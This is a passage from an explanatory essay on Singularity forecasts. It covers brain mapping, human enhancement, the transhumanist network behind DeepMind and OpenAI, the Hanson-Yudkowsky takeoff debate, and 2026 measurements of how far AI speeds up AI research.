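Storing that much data is expensive, but tracing the neurons is harder. The fly map took about 33 person-years of human correction after software had done most of the work. If the effort grew in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain would need

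33 × 620,000 ≈ 20 million person-years

A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping even a whole mouse brain would cost at least $7.5 billion, mostly for correcting errors in the map.

Simulation may be the hardest stage, because a map of which neurons connect leaves out much of what determines a brain's behaviour. It shows little about how strong the connections are or how they change with experience. Biologists have had the roundworm's complete wiring map for forty years, yet no simulation reproduces the animal's full behaviour. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also influence each other with chemicals released outside the synapses.

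Simple simulations can still be informative. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model of nearly the whole fly brain, using the wiring map and one basic rule for when a neuron fires. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons a fly needs to start feeding. The mouse project recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the animal watched videos and then mapped the same tissue, so researchers can check how well structure predicts function. But predicting a fly's feeding reflex is still very far from reproducing a person's memories.

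Pessimistic forecasts about uploading have held up so far, including Yudkowsky's view that it was much too slow to be the first route to superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil's forecast that AI would copy the brain's design from detailed scans has fared badly, since language models were already passing university exams by the time the wiring map of an adult fly's brain was complete.

### Implants, embryos and edited genes

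Some transhumanists thought human enhancement was a safer route because the first superhuman minds would start out as people. None of its three main branches today has yet produced anyone with superhuman intelligence.

Brain implants have made the most visible progress. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, puts more than 1,000 electrodes into the part of the brain that plans movement, so that paralysed people can control a computer by thinking. It had 21 people in its trials in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. In a separate study at the University of California, Davis, an implant with 256 electrodes turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with about 97 percent accuracy. He communicated at around 32 words a minute, about a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation.

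This is a great benefit for someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person can already communicate with a computer faster by typing or talking, without brain surgery. The electrodes can also shift, as most of the threads did in Neuralink's first patient. These trials aim to restore lost abilities, and nobody yet knows how to make an implant that would improve a healthy person's ability to do research.

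Embryo selection could in principle raise intelligence, but only slightly with present knowledge. Parents who use in-vitro fertilization can have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest genetic score for a trait. The expected gain in IQ is approximately

gain = e × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the differences in IQ that the score predicts. The formula divides by two because siblings differ genetically less than strangers do. e is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. If the score predicts 5 percent of the differences, choosing among five embryos gains about 2.8 points, and among ten about 3.7. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues reached a similar figure of about 2.5 points in 2019.

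Better scores would increase the gain, but only in proportion to the square root of R², so doubling the gain takes a score that explains four times as much of the variance. Since 2025 at least two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, have offered parents scores for intelligence. No trial has followed the resulting children to see whether the predictions hold. Even if they do, a child born in 2026 will not be doing research before the late 2040s.

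Gene editing has advanced quickly in medicine. By February 2025 there had been about 250 clinical trials, and regulators had approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease. That same month, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby with a rare liver disorder an edit designed for him alone. These treatments change one or a few genes in an organ that doctors can reach, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. A 2022 analysis of three million people, led by Aysu Okbay, found nearly 4,000 variants linked to years of education, and together they predicted only 12 to 16 percent of the differences between people. Editing them all would be far beyond present methods, even if it were legal to implant an edited embryo.

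The most successful amplification of human intelligence has come from tools outside the body. Vinge counted a person with a good workstation as a kind of enhanced intelligence, and a scientist who works with a language model fits that description much better than any implant patient does. AI made this enhancement possible, whereas many people had expected enhancement to come first.

### Is AI now speeding up the others?

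Bostrom thought that superintelligence would produce nanotechnology soon after it arrived. No superintelligence exists yet to test this, but weaker AI is already useful in the fields that people once expected to come before superintelligence.

AI has had its clearest effect on brain mapping. Neural networks did most of the tracing for the fly and mouse maps, and people could not have traced the fly's 139,255 neurons by hand in any reasonable time. Better networks could reduce the 20 million person-years needed to map a human brain, because most of that time would be spent correcting software errors. They would not supply the information about synapse strength that the images leave out. Neural networks also decode the signals from speech implants, and a language model helps to choose the most likely words.

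AI's largest contribution to nanotechnology has been in work on proteins. In his first technical paper, in 1981, Drexler proposed using designed proteins to build the first molecular machines, and in 2003 he still listed protein engineering among the fields making progress towards his goal. AI has since transformed protein engineering. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins, and related programs design new ones that laboratories can make. But these proteins work in water and cannot yet build the hard materials Drexler had in mind.

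AI has begun to operate the microscopes as well. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have trained a system that moves individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. Working atom by atom is slow, and this could help because a program can repeat the same delicate operation all night. But CBN's most striking improvement was a tool that removed a silicon atom on every attempt, while the earlier one had succeeded less than half the time. Chemists achieved this by comparing the strengths of two bonds and redesigning the molecule. Blue and colleagues mention machine learning only as one possible way to classify their images.

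So far, AI has helped most with interpreting data and searching through designs. It has done less to shorten steps in the physical world, such as cooling a microscope to 4 kelvin, finding volunteers for brain surgery or waiting for a child to grow up.

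## Did takeoff need a movement, rich backers and a willing public?

Yudkowsky believed that building AI before the nanotechnology deadline would take the right people and politics as well as the right inventions. His plan of 2000 listed the circumstances that would make the path easiest and safest. Silicon Valley would need rich Singularitarians, open-source programmers would need to believe in seed AI, and executives would have to accept AI in their companies. The owners of supercomputers would have to believe in the project, or look the other way when it was time to run the final program. Politicians would have to leave it alone, television would have to ignore it, and technophobes would need something else to worry about. He counted on a new AI industry for most of the labour.

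He thought this path was "probably not" possible. It required that nobody outside a small circle of technology enthusiasts hear about the Singularity, or believe it if they did, and he thought the idea was too powerful to stay hidden.

The same document contains a rule that makes much of this effort look unnecessary. Dan Clemmensen, who had suggested the self-optimizing compiler, held that "the existing system suffices to permit technological advance to the singularity." He thought a moderate change to society would hardly affect the date, and a radical one would probably delay it because of the upheaval, even if the new system worked better. Yudkowsky called this Clemmensen's Law and shortened it to "Don't meddle." He took it as advice to stay out of social and political causes, and evidently didn't count fundraising and recruitment as meddling. Read literally, though, the law also applies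 to his own plan, because a small movement is a moderate change.

In his comment for the 1998 exchange, David Brin thought a singularity was likely, partly because he found the alternative too awful to accept. Weapons of mass destruction were spreading to small groups and individuals, so he thought people would have to become wiser quickly. He also considered Western society a historical oddity because it encouraged individualism and suspicion of authority, which most cultures had suppressed. He worried that it could collapse before reaching a singularity if people came to distrust even their best institutions. Brin credited science, justice, democracy and free markets to open information, which lets people hold one another to account, and he considered that accountability essential.

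### How much to tell whom

Yudkowsky organized his publicity around a scale of Future Shock Levels. It measures the most advanced technology a person is comfortable with, which may be much less advanced than others they have heard of.

| Level | Comfortable with | Typical people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | everyday technology | most of the public, journalists, politicians |
| 1 | virtual reality, living to 100 | programmers, early adopters |
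| 2 | medical immortality, travel between planets | science-fiction fans |
| 3 | nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | transhumanists |
| 4 | the Singularity | Singularitarians |

Yudkowsky advised writers to avoid jumps of more than two levels. For readers at level 1 or 2, he recommended mentioning nanotechnology and AI but leaving out godlike superintelligences and the feedback that would produce them. He admitted that the general public might eventually have to jump three levels, because writers could say little about the Singularity below level 3.

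He also divided documents into three steps. A first-step document, such as a magazine article or a television interview, reaches people who have never heard of the Singularity. It points interested readers or viewers to a second-step website, which leads the committed to technical papers. His rule for simplifying, "Invariance under the whole story", let a writer leave things out as long as the reasoning and the emotions stayed the same once the reader knew everything. Under this rule, he ruled out describing the Singularity as a group of mildly enhanced humans helping with science, because he did not believe that himself. He recommended staying vague instead, so that readers would picture whatever they could accept.

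This is more scrupulous than most publicity, but it works only for people who keep reading. Someone who stops after the magazine article gets a picture that the writer expects to prove far too tame.

Yudkowsky estimated that producing one useful Singularitarian took at least 1,000 readers, or perhaps a tenth as many if they were already at level 2 or 3. At those rates, a couple of dozen helpers would require about 24,000 ordinary readers, or 2,400 at those levels. In the short term he was looking for a few founders, donors, writers and exceptional programmers. He wanted to put off addressing the general public until the subject was about to reach them anyway.

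### Engineers, voters and investors

Yudkowsky thought a large part of the population would probably react badly, either on principle or because of reflexes learned from *Star Trek*. He considered a complete American ban on AI research unlikely unless the Singularity became a major public issue, but he wanted the project to be able to evade regulation as well as oppose it. He proposed that it keep copies of its work offshore and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. In the worst case, contributors would go underground and submit encrypted code anonymously.

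He also distrusted the board of his own future institute. In his "nightmare scenario", the seed AI is ready to run and the directors, who had only thought the Singularity sounded cool, lose their nerve or start meddling with the design. To prevent this, he wanted staff to be free to leave with the code, and the institute to publish its accounts and salaries. He thought choosing the AI's goals was an engineering question that no board, government or worldwide vote should decide.

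Publishing the accounts would have pleased Brin, but the rest of the arrangement conflicts with his condition of mutual accountability, because it kept outsiders from correcting the engineers' mistakes. Yudkowsky soon concluded that he had been wrong to expect a superintelligence to follow human morality. If his engineers had been ready to run the program before he changed his mind, nobody else would have had the authority to stop them.

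He rejected venture capital too. He thought an investor would probably demand a proprietary design, which would mean ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. He also doubted that any investor would back people who were "trying to bring about the end of the human condition" and regarded profit as a pleasant side effect.

### The crash, Bill Joy and the Stanford debate

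Yudkowsky announced his plan ten weeks before the dot-com boom peaked. He described how Eric Raymond, an advocate of open-source software, woke up to find his small share of a newly listed Linux company worth $36 million. Yudkowsky doubted that such "loony stock valuations" would last another five years. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002, which wiped out many of the fortunes he had hoped to draw on.

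He had also wanted favourable ideas about the Singularity to reach the public before hostile ones, and named *Wired* as a magazine to write for. In April 2000 *Wired* instead printed a long warning, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He traced his alarm to a hotel bar in 1998, where Kurzweil gave him part of an unpublished book. According to one passage, people would drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy found the reasoning persuasive, then discovered that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He decided that Kaczynski's crimes and hatred of technology did not refute the argument.

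Joy's own case concerned genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon had long required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would need little more than knowledge, so a small group could misuse them, and their products could copy themselves. Companies were also developing them for profit, so governments could not confine the work to secret laboratories. Joy considered escaping into space, which would leave most people behind, and building defensive shields, which he thought would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", or giving up certain kinds of research.

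Joy's precedent for relinquishment was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. This example is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost two decades. Joy was more convincing about why relinquishment would be hard. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from similar-looking legitimate research, and companies would have to reveal their trade secrets. He expected habit, competition and the economic system to drive an arms race even without an enemy.

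That same month Joy took part in a symposium at Stanford. The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, names Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, as the organizer. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called it the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. Ralph Merkle and Moravec opposed relinquishment, with some support from Kurzweil. John Holland, a pioneer of programs that evolve, compared AI to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions without a good enough theory. John Koza, who worked in the same field, reported that a program needed about 10¹⁵ operations to learn something equivalent to one second of brain activity, which he considered a huge barrier. Kurzweil argued more convincingly that once a program has learned a skill, anyone can copy it without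 limit.

Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, doubted that the money would come. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) reports that at a conference at the university that October, he predicted that nothing Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec foresaw would happen, because he did not see society investing "billions of dollars to create robots that exceed human capabilities." He was talking about robots, but companies have since spent far more than that on AI.

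### From the Singularity Summit to DeepMind and OpenAI

The best-documented link between this network and the AI industry is the founding of DeepMind in London in 2010. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, said in 2011 that he saw a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He later told TIME that he had arrived at this forecast about a decade before 2011, as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. This is first-hand evidence that a book from the movement shaped a founder's expectations, though he was recalling it more than twenty years later.

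The money came through the same circle of people. From 2006 the Singularity Institute held the Singularity Summit. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, describes it as Yudkowsky's annual conference on AI, funded by the investor Peter Thiel. According to *Book Review*, an essay on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg brought his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *DeepMind and Google*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, describes Hassabis walking nervously to a podium in San Francisco that August to talk about how to build general AI.

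Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and knew that he loved chess. At a party at Thiel's home, Hassabis talked to him about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, and Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who shared Yudkowsky's concern about AI, is also often named as a founding investor. According to a correction apparently written by Tallinn, in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, his fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent.

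Thiel's support did not last. According to *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's history, Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else did, but by late 2012 he considered it too expensive and too mainstream to keep funding. Hassabis disliked raising money and sold the company to Google in 2014.

DeepMind's sale to Google helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. According to *Book Review*, Elon Musk owned a small part of DeepMind and boasted about it to Google's Larry Page, which started the bidding war that Google won. Hassabis insisted on a committee to oversee how Google used the technology, and invited Musk to join. The committee held a tense meeting at Musk's company SpaceX and no longer exists. In 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a rival, and announced $1 billion in pledges from donors including Thiel.

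In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up general AI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a man who by then wanted the work stopped, so the claim that Yudkowsky had done the most deserves some doubt. But Altman was describing his own company's origins and had no obvious reason to invent Yudkowsky's influence.

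### What the network can claim

These accounts show that the network changed who started the first companies and where those companies got their early money. They are much weaker evidence that it produced the technology. The Toronto group behind the 2012 image-recognition model and the Google researchers who designed the transformer did not depend on money from Singularitarians.

In a comment at Roots of Progress, Max More went further, crediting the movement's members with inventing Bitcoin and developing AI and neural networks, among much else. Hal Finney did receive the first bitcoin payment, but nobody has established who created the currency, and people outside the movement developed neural networks over several decades. There is better support for More's claims that Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in the Extropians' discussions, and that Silicon Valley later gave millions to organizations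 that grew out of them.

The sums were tiny by today's standards. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly $7,500 a second.

| Sum | Time in which buyers spent as much on AI chips in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| $404,000, the Foresight Institute's spending in 1997 | 54 seconds |
| $2.25 million, Thiel's investment in DeepMind | 5 minutes |
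| $10 million, the middle stage of Yudkowsky's plan | 22 minutes |
| $1 billion, the top of his range | 37 hours |

Thiel's investment in DeepMind was small, but it may have mattered a great deal because few investors in 2010 would consider a company that wanted to build general AI. Without him, DeepMind might have failed or found the money elsewhere a year or two later, and there is no evidence to settle which. By 2012 the success of neural networks was drawing in large companies that had their own reasons to invest, so the transhumanist network could hardly have brought the industry forward by more than a few years.

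Yudkowsky's other conditions were only partly met. An AI industry appeared, and executives and computer vendors welcomed it. But paid employees did most of the work, and few resembled the committed volunteers he had imagined. Even at DeepMind, according to *Book Review*, the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, never believed in a world-changing superintelligence, and Hassabis never persuaded the rest of the company of it. Donations were not enough for OpenAI either, and it turned to investors in 2019. It reported in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Proprietary, investor-funded companies, which Yudkowsky had thought too slow, became the usual builders of advanced AI.

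Yudkowsky had also worried about demand for hardware. The cost of a chip factory kept doubling, and in 1999 people were beginning to wonder whether they needed faster computers. He wanted to encourage software that used massive amounts of computing power, so that chipmakers would keep investing. Video games created that demand without any help from Singularitarians, and gamers' spending funded the graphics processors that AI later used.

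On the whole, the evidence favours Clemmensen. Ordinary markets supplied most of the money, hardware and labour, and the movement helped mainly by making a few early introductions. Clemmensen's Law can't explain the timing, though, because a system that eventually suffices could do so at any date. Brin's condition held better in research than in the control of companies. Published papers let laboratories build on one another's discoveries, but DeepMind's attempt at outside oversight failed within a few years.

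### The public and the politicians

OpenAI alone counted 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), so the subject of AI has long since spread beyond the small audience that Yudkowsky thought safest. People can use a chatbot without accepting the idea of a Singularity, and the public expects less from AI than its builders do. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports surveys in which 91 percent of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed about its future, much as people at different shock levels would. However, the figures measure only expectations, and a person can expect powerful AI while wanting to prevent it.

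Some politicians do want to prevent a takeoff. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would prohibit AI that builds better AI, which is what a seed AI is supposed to do. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

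The bill revives Joy's idea of relinquishment and faces the difficulty he described, that it is hard to separate the forbidden technology from the legitimate one. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the ban would reach systems already in use. The industry has also changed its attitude to regulation since Yudkowsky hoped politicians would stay away. In June 2026 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wanted "smart regulation" that could keep up with them. He also said that within ten years people would realize they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

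Political opposition therefore came too late to show whether AI could have reached its present level despite a hostile government. Events so far are consistent with Yudkowsky's forecast that a ban was unlikely unless the Singularity became a major public issue. It has now become one, and Congress has yet to decide.

### Is it a secular religion?

Critics have often called the movement millenarian, meaning that its members expected a sudden event to replace the present order with a perfected world. Much of the criticism came from people who took the Singularity seriously. Brin placed the movement in a long line of others that hoped to transcend the human condition through knowledge, among them Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, and enthusiasm for nuclear power and space colonies. He noticed that such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society, which has not always been kind to "nerds".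 Damien Broderick regretted that the predicted dates fell so close to those of religious prophecies. Sandberg warned that claiming nothing can be predicted about life after the Singularity ends discussion, much as appealing to the will of God does.

Yudkowsky's publicity plan supports the comparison. He wanted a "Silicon Crusade", joked about his fellow Singularitarians' "fanatic and ascetic devotion", and told writers to make readers feel "the holiness of creating a new mind unmarred by hate". He chose this language because he thought only an idealistic appeal could compete with the belief that unnatural things are immoral.

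Scholars later developed the charge. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, argued in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* that Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which people escape a flawed world and receive new, purified bodies. James Hughes, a sociologist and prominent transhumanist, treated hopes for a Singularity as one of many forms of millennial thinking in a 2008 essay. He warned that such thinking distorts judgement by making people too hopeful, too fearful or too fatalistic, but accepted that it can also move them to useful action.

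Brown and Duguid, social critics of technology, made a similar argument in their reply to Joy's essay. They recalled that in the 1950s some futurists had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened, though the weapons were real and the pessimists had good reason to worry.

Resemblance to a religion does not show that a forecast is false. Joy made a similar point about Kaczynski, that an argument can be sound whoever makes it and whatever their motives. These forecasts also rested on measurable things, such as the price of computing, and Vinge described in advance what the world would look like if no Singularity came. Broderick, who shared the worry about religious overtones, concluded that the subject needed hard thinking and public debate instead of reverence.

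The charge is more useful as a warning about habits such as expecting salvation within one's own lifetime or giving a small group the decisive role. Some believers resisted these habits better than others. Bostrom added postscripts to his hardware forecast as evidence came in, and Yudkowsky publicly discarded nearly everything he had written before 2003. Kurzweil has kept the same dates for human-level AI and the Singularity for two decades.

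## Has AI sped up research and the economy suddenly or gradually?

Yudkowsky expected one program to transform the planet within days or weeks of passing human level, while Hanson and More expected the whole economy to accelerate together over years. These forecasts have different implications for how fast AI progresses, how much of the work of building AI is done by AI, how fast output grows, and what happens to employment.

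| What one can measure | Hard takeoff | Fast but gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of AI progress | ordinary until a program can improve itself, then a leap in one project | rises in steps, at several companies at about the same time |
| AI's share of AI research | goes from small to nearly total very quickly | grows over years, with people as the bottleneck for most of that time |
| Output growth | little change beforehand, then too fast for statisticians to follow | climbs visibly from about 3 percent a year to 10, 30 and more |
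| Employment | little change beforehand | machines take over some jobs while others grow, until they can do nearly everything |

People who expect a hard takeoff expect the economy to look ordinary until shortly before it, so ordinary growth figures are only weak evidence against their view. They are also weak evidence against Hanson, since in his illustration faster growth first becomes noticeable in 2041. The evidence of 2026 is a better test of what each side expected about who would build advanced AI, with what resources, and how much each improvement would help with the next.

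### The debate of 2008

In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would speed up research and the economy suddenly or gradually. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. Tools had always helped improve other tools, he wrote, but bursts of such improvement usually ran out quickly, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed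 the growth rate of the world economy.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century before almost anyone else, and his skilled team worked on it for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team. He argued that a tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

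Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains, and that even farming was too low a standard. He thought Engelbart's tools had done too little to improve the ability to make tools. He called the missing factor "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term, and did not see why AIs would build on their past successes any more than human teams with tools do.

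Yudkowsky's best illustration of a threshold between ordinary and explosive self-improvement was the first nuclear reactor. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until each neutron produced, on average, 1.0006 new ones. The reaction had died away while that number was below 1, but now it doubled every couple of minutes, although the last layer of bricks was much like the others. Fermi could measure the number as the pile grew, but nobody has measured the equivalent for AI. Hanson wanted people to test theories on familiar cases before applying them to a machine that did not exist.

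Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed widely about speed. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's forecasts, he suggested when pressed that output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, once the AI had nanotechnology. That is 66 doublings, or about one every two and a half hours. Hanson's forecast, also radical, was that output would double every week to month.

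In a live rematch in 2011, Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small programming team adds a few deep insights to what others have published, then writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. His reasons included that a person's genes fit in less than a gigabyte of data and that humans far outperform chimpanzees, whose brains have mostly the same design.

### What AI's development has settled

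Companies, rather than a team in a basement, built the AI of 2026. They used tens of thousands of chips and much of the text on the internet, and they sold weaker versions to the public at every stage. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* concludes that Hanson's side fits this history better, because Hanson had stressed computing power and content, his term for the knowledge inside a system. But he did not foresee today's methods either. During the debate he praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, whereas modern networks acquire their content through a general learning procedure. Yudkowsky had more reason to expect a few general ideas to achieve a lot.

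Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. Leaked information, shared standards and common suppliers keep competitors close together. A competitor can pull away when a design depends on a few crucial choices or when an advantage grows with each success. Most of the conditions that keep competitors close have held in AI. Google published the transformer, the leading companies train similar networks on similar chips, and researchers change employers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best downloadable models are only some months behind.

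One of those conditions may be weakening. When outside evaluators examined Anthropic's research in 2026, the company removed much of their evidence before publication, saying rivals could use it to speed up their own work. If companies keep such methods secret, Hanson's list implies that the leader's advantage will grow.

Yudkowsky's central claim was about what happens once a program can do AI research without people. No such program exists, so events since 2008 have tested only what he said about the period before takeoff. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that experts at a workshop on automated AI research disagreed about what the use of AI in research meant. Some saw it as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration were on the way. Others considered it a mundane extension of ordinary software.

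### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind has provided evidence for both sides. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means the whole process, not just single tasks. It also found that AI was taking over some parts of the research, but that people were still involved.

According to the same Google report, summarized in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code. Between April and September, the share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44 to 91 percent. But about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

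These figures are compatible with the finding of no acceleration. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

People can use AI for nearly everything and still not go much faster. If the 12 percent of code changes that needed no repeated help took no time at all, and AI saved no time on the others, programming would go 1 ÷ 0.88 = 1.14 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up by less, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for the results. These assumptions understate the gain, since AI surely saves some time on the other 88 percent too.

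On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, appeared to contradict the report. According to The News International, he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. DeepMind had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

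Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the remark was the newspaper's summary, not a quotation, and that Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much the technique had helped. Earlier that month he had described AI agents as controlling only a slice of the computing used to train the next generation. The only measured gain Faisal mentions is small. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve program made one part of the Gemini software 23 percent faster, which shortened training by about 1 percent. By the formula above, that part accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time.

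The two accounts may differ partly because they cover different periods, since three of the four models came out after Argon. Kavukcuoglu also had a reason to stress that spending on AI was producing results, because a month before he spoke, investors worried about that spending had cut about half a trillion dollars from Alphabet's market value in one day. A company writing a safety report is instead tempted to play down acceleration, because a finding that it was rapid would raise awkward questions about the company's safeguards. But the report gives measurements, so it deserves more weight than the interview.

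### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

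METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

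How much of this was AI's doing is a separate question. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Its tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Applying that share to the different estimates shows how wide the uncertainty is:

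| Estimate of the new pace (old pace = 1) | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 1.7 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 2.5 |

At the bottom of this range, Google and Anthropic are level, and at the top, Anthropic has a lead that should soon become obvious in its products. Outsiders cannot narrow the range by themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called a speed-up above 2 plausible. It also reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

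Such a small numerical difference matters because companies tie warnings to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A doubling in about a year is fast compared with any other industry, but it is far too slow for the takeoff Yudkowsky described in 2008, and it has happened in a company with competitors close behind. This is roughly what gradualists would expect at this stage. However, if AI does its share of the work almost instantly, steady progress in automation would still produce most of the acceleration near the end. Automating half of the work would double the overall speed, automating 90 percent would multiply it by 10, and automating 99 percent would multiply it by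 100. The main argument that this won't happen is that some of the remaining work is not human work. Experiments need chips, and a faster researcher still has to wait for a training run to finish.

### How much faster do researchers and programmers work?

Other 2026 evidence points to large gains for individuals and smaller ones for the whole process. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. He also proposed watching the rental price of chips, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly while chips remain scarce, because each chip can then do more valuable work. He thought prices might have begun to rise.

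Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found in models' abilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. METR's result has the same limitation, because it covers well-specified tasks.

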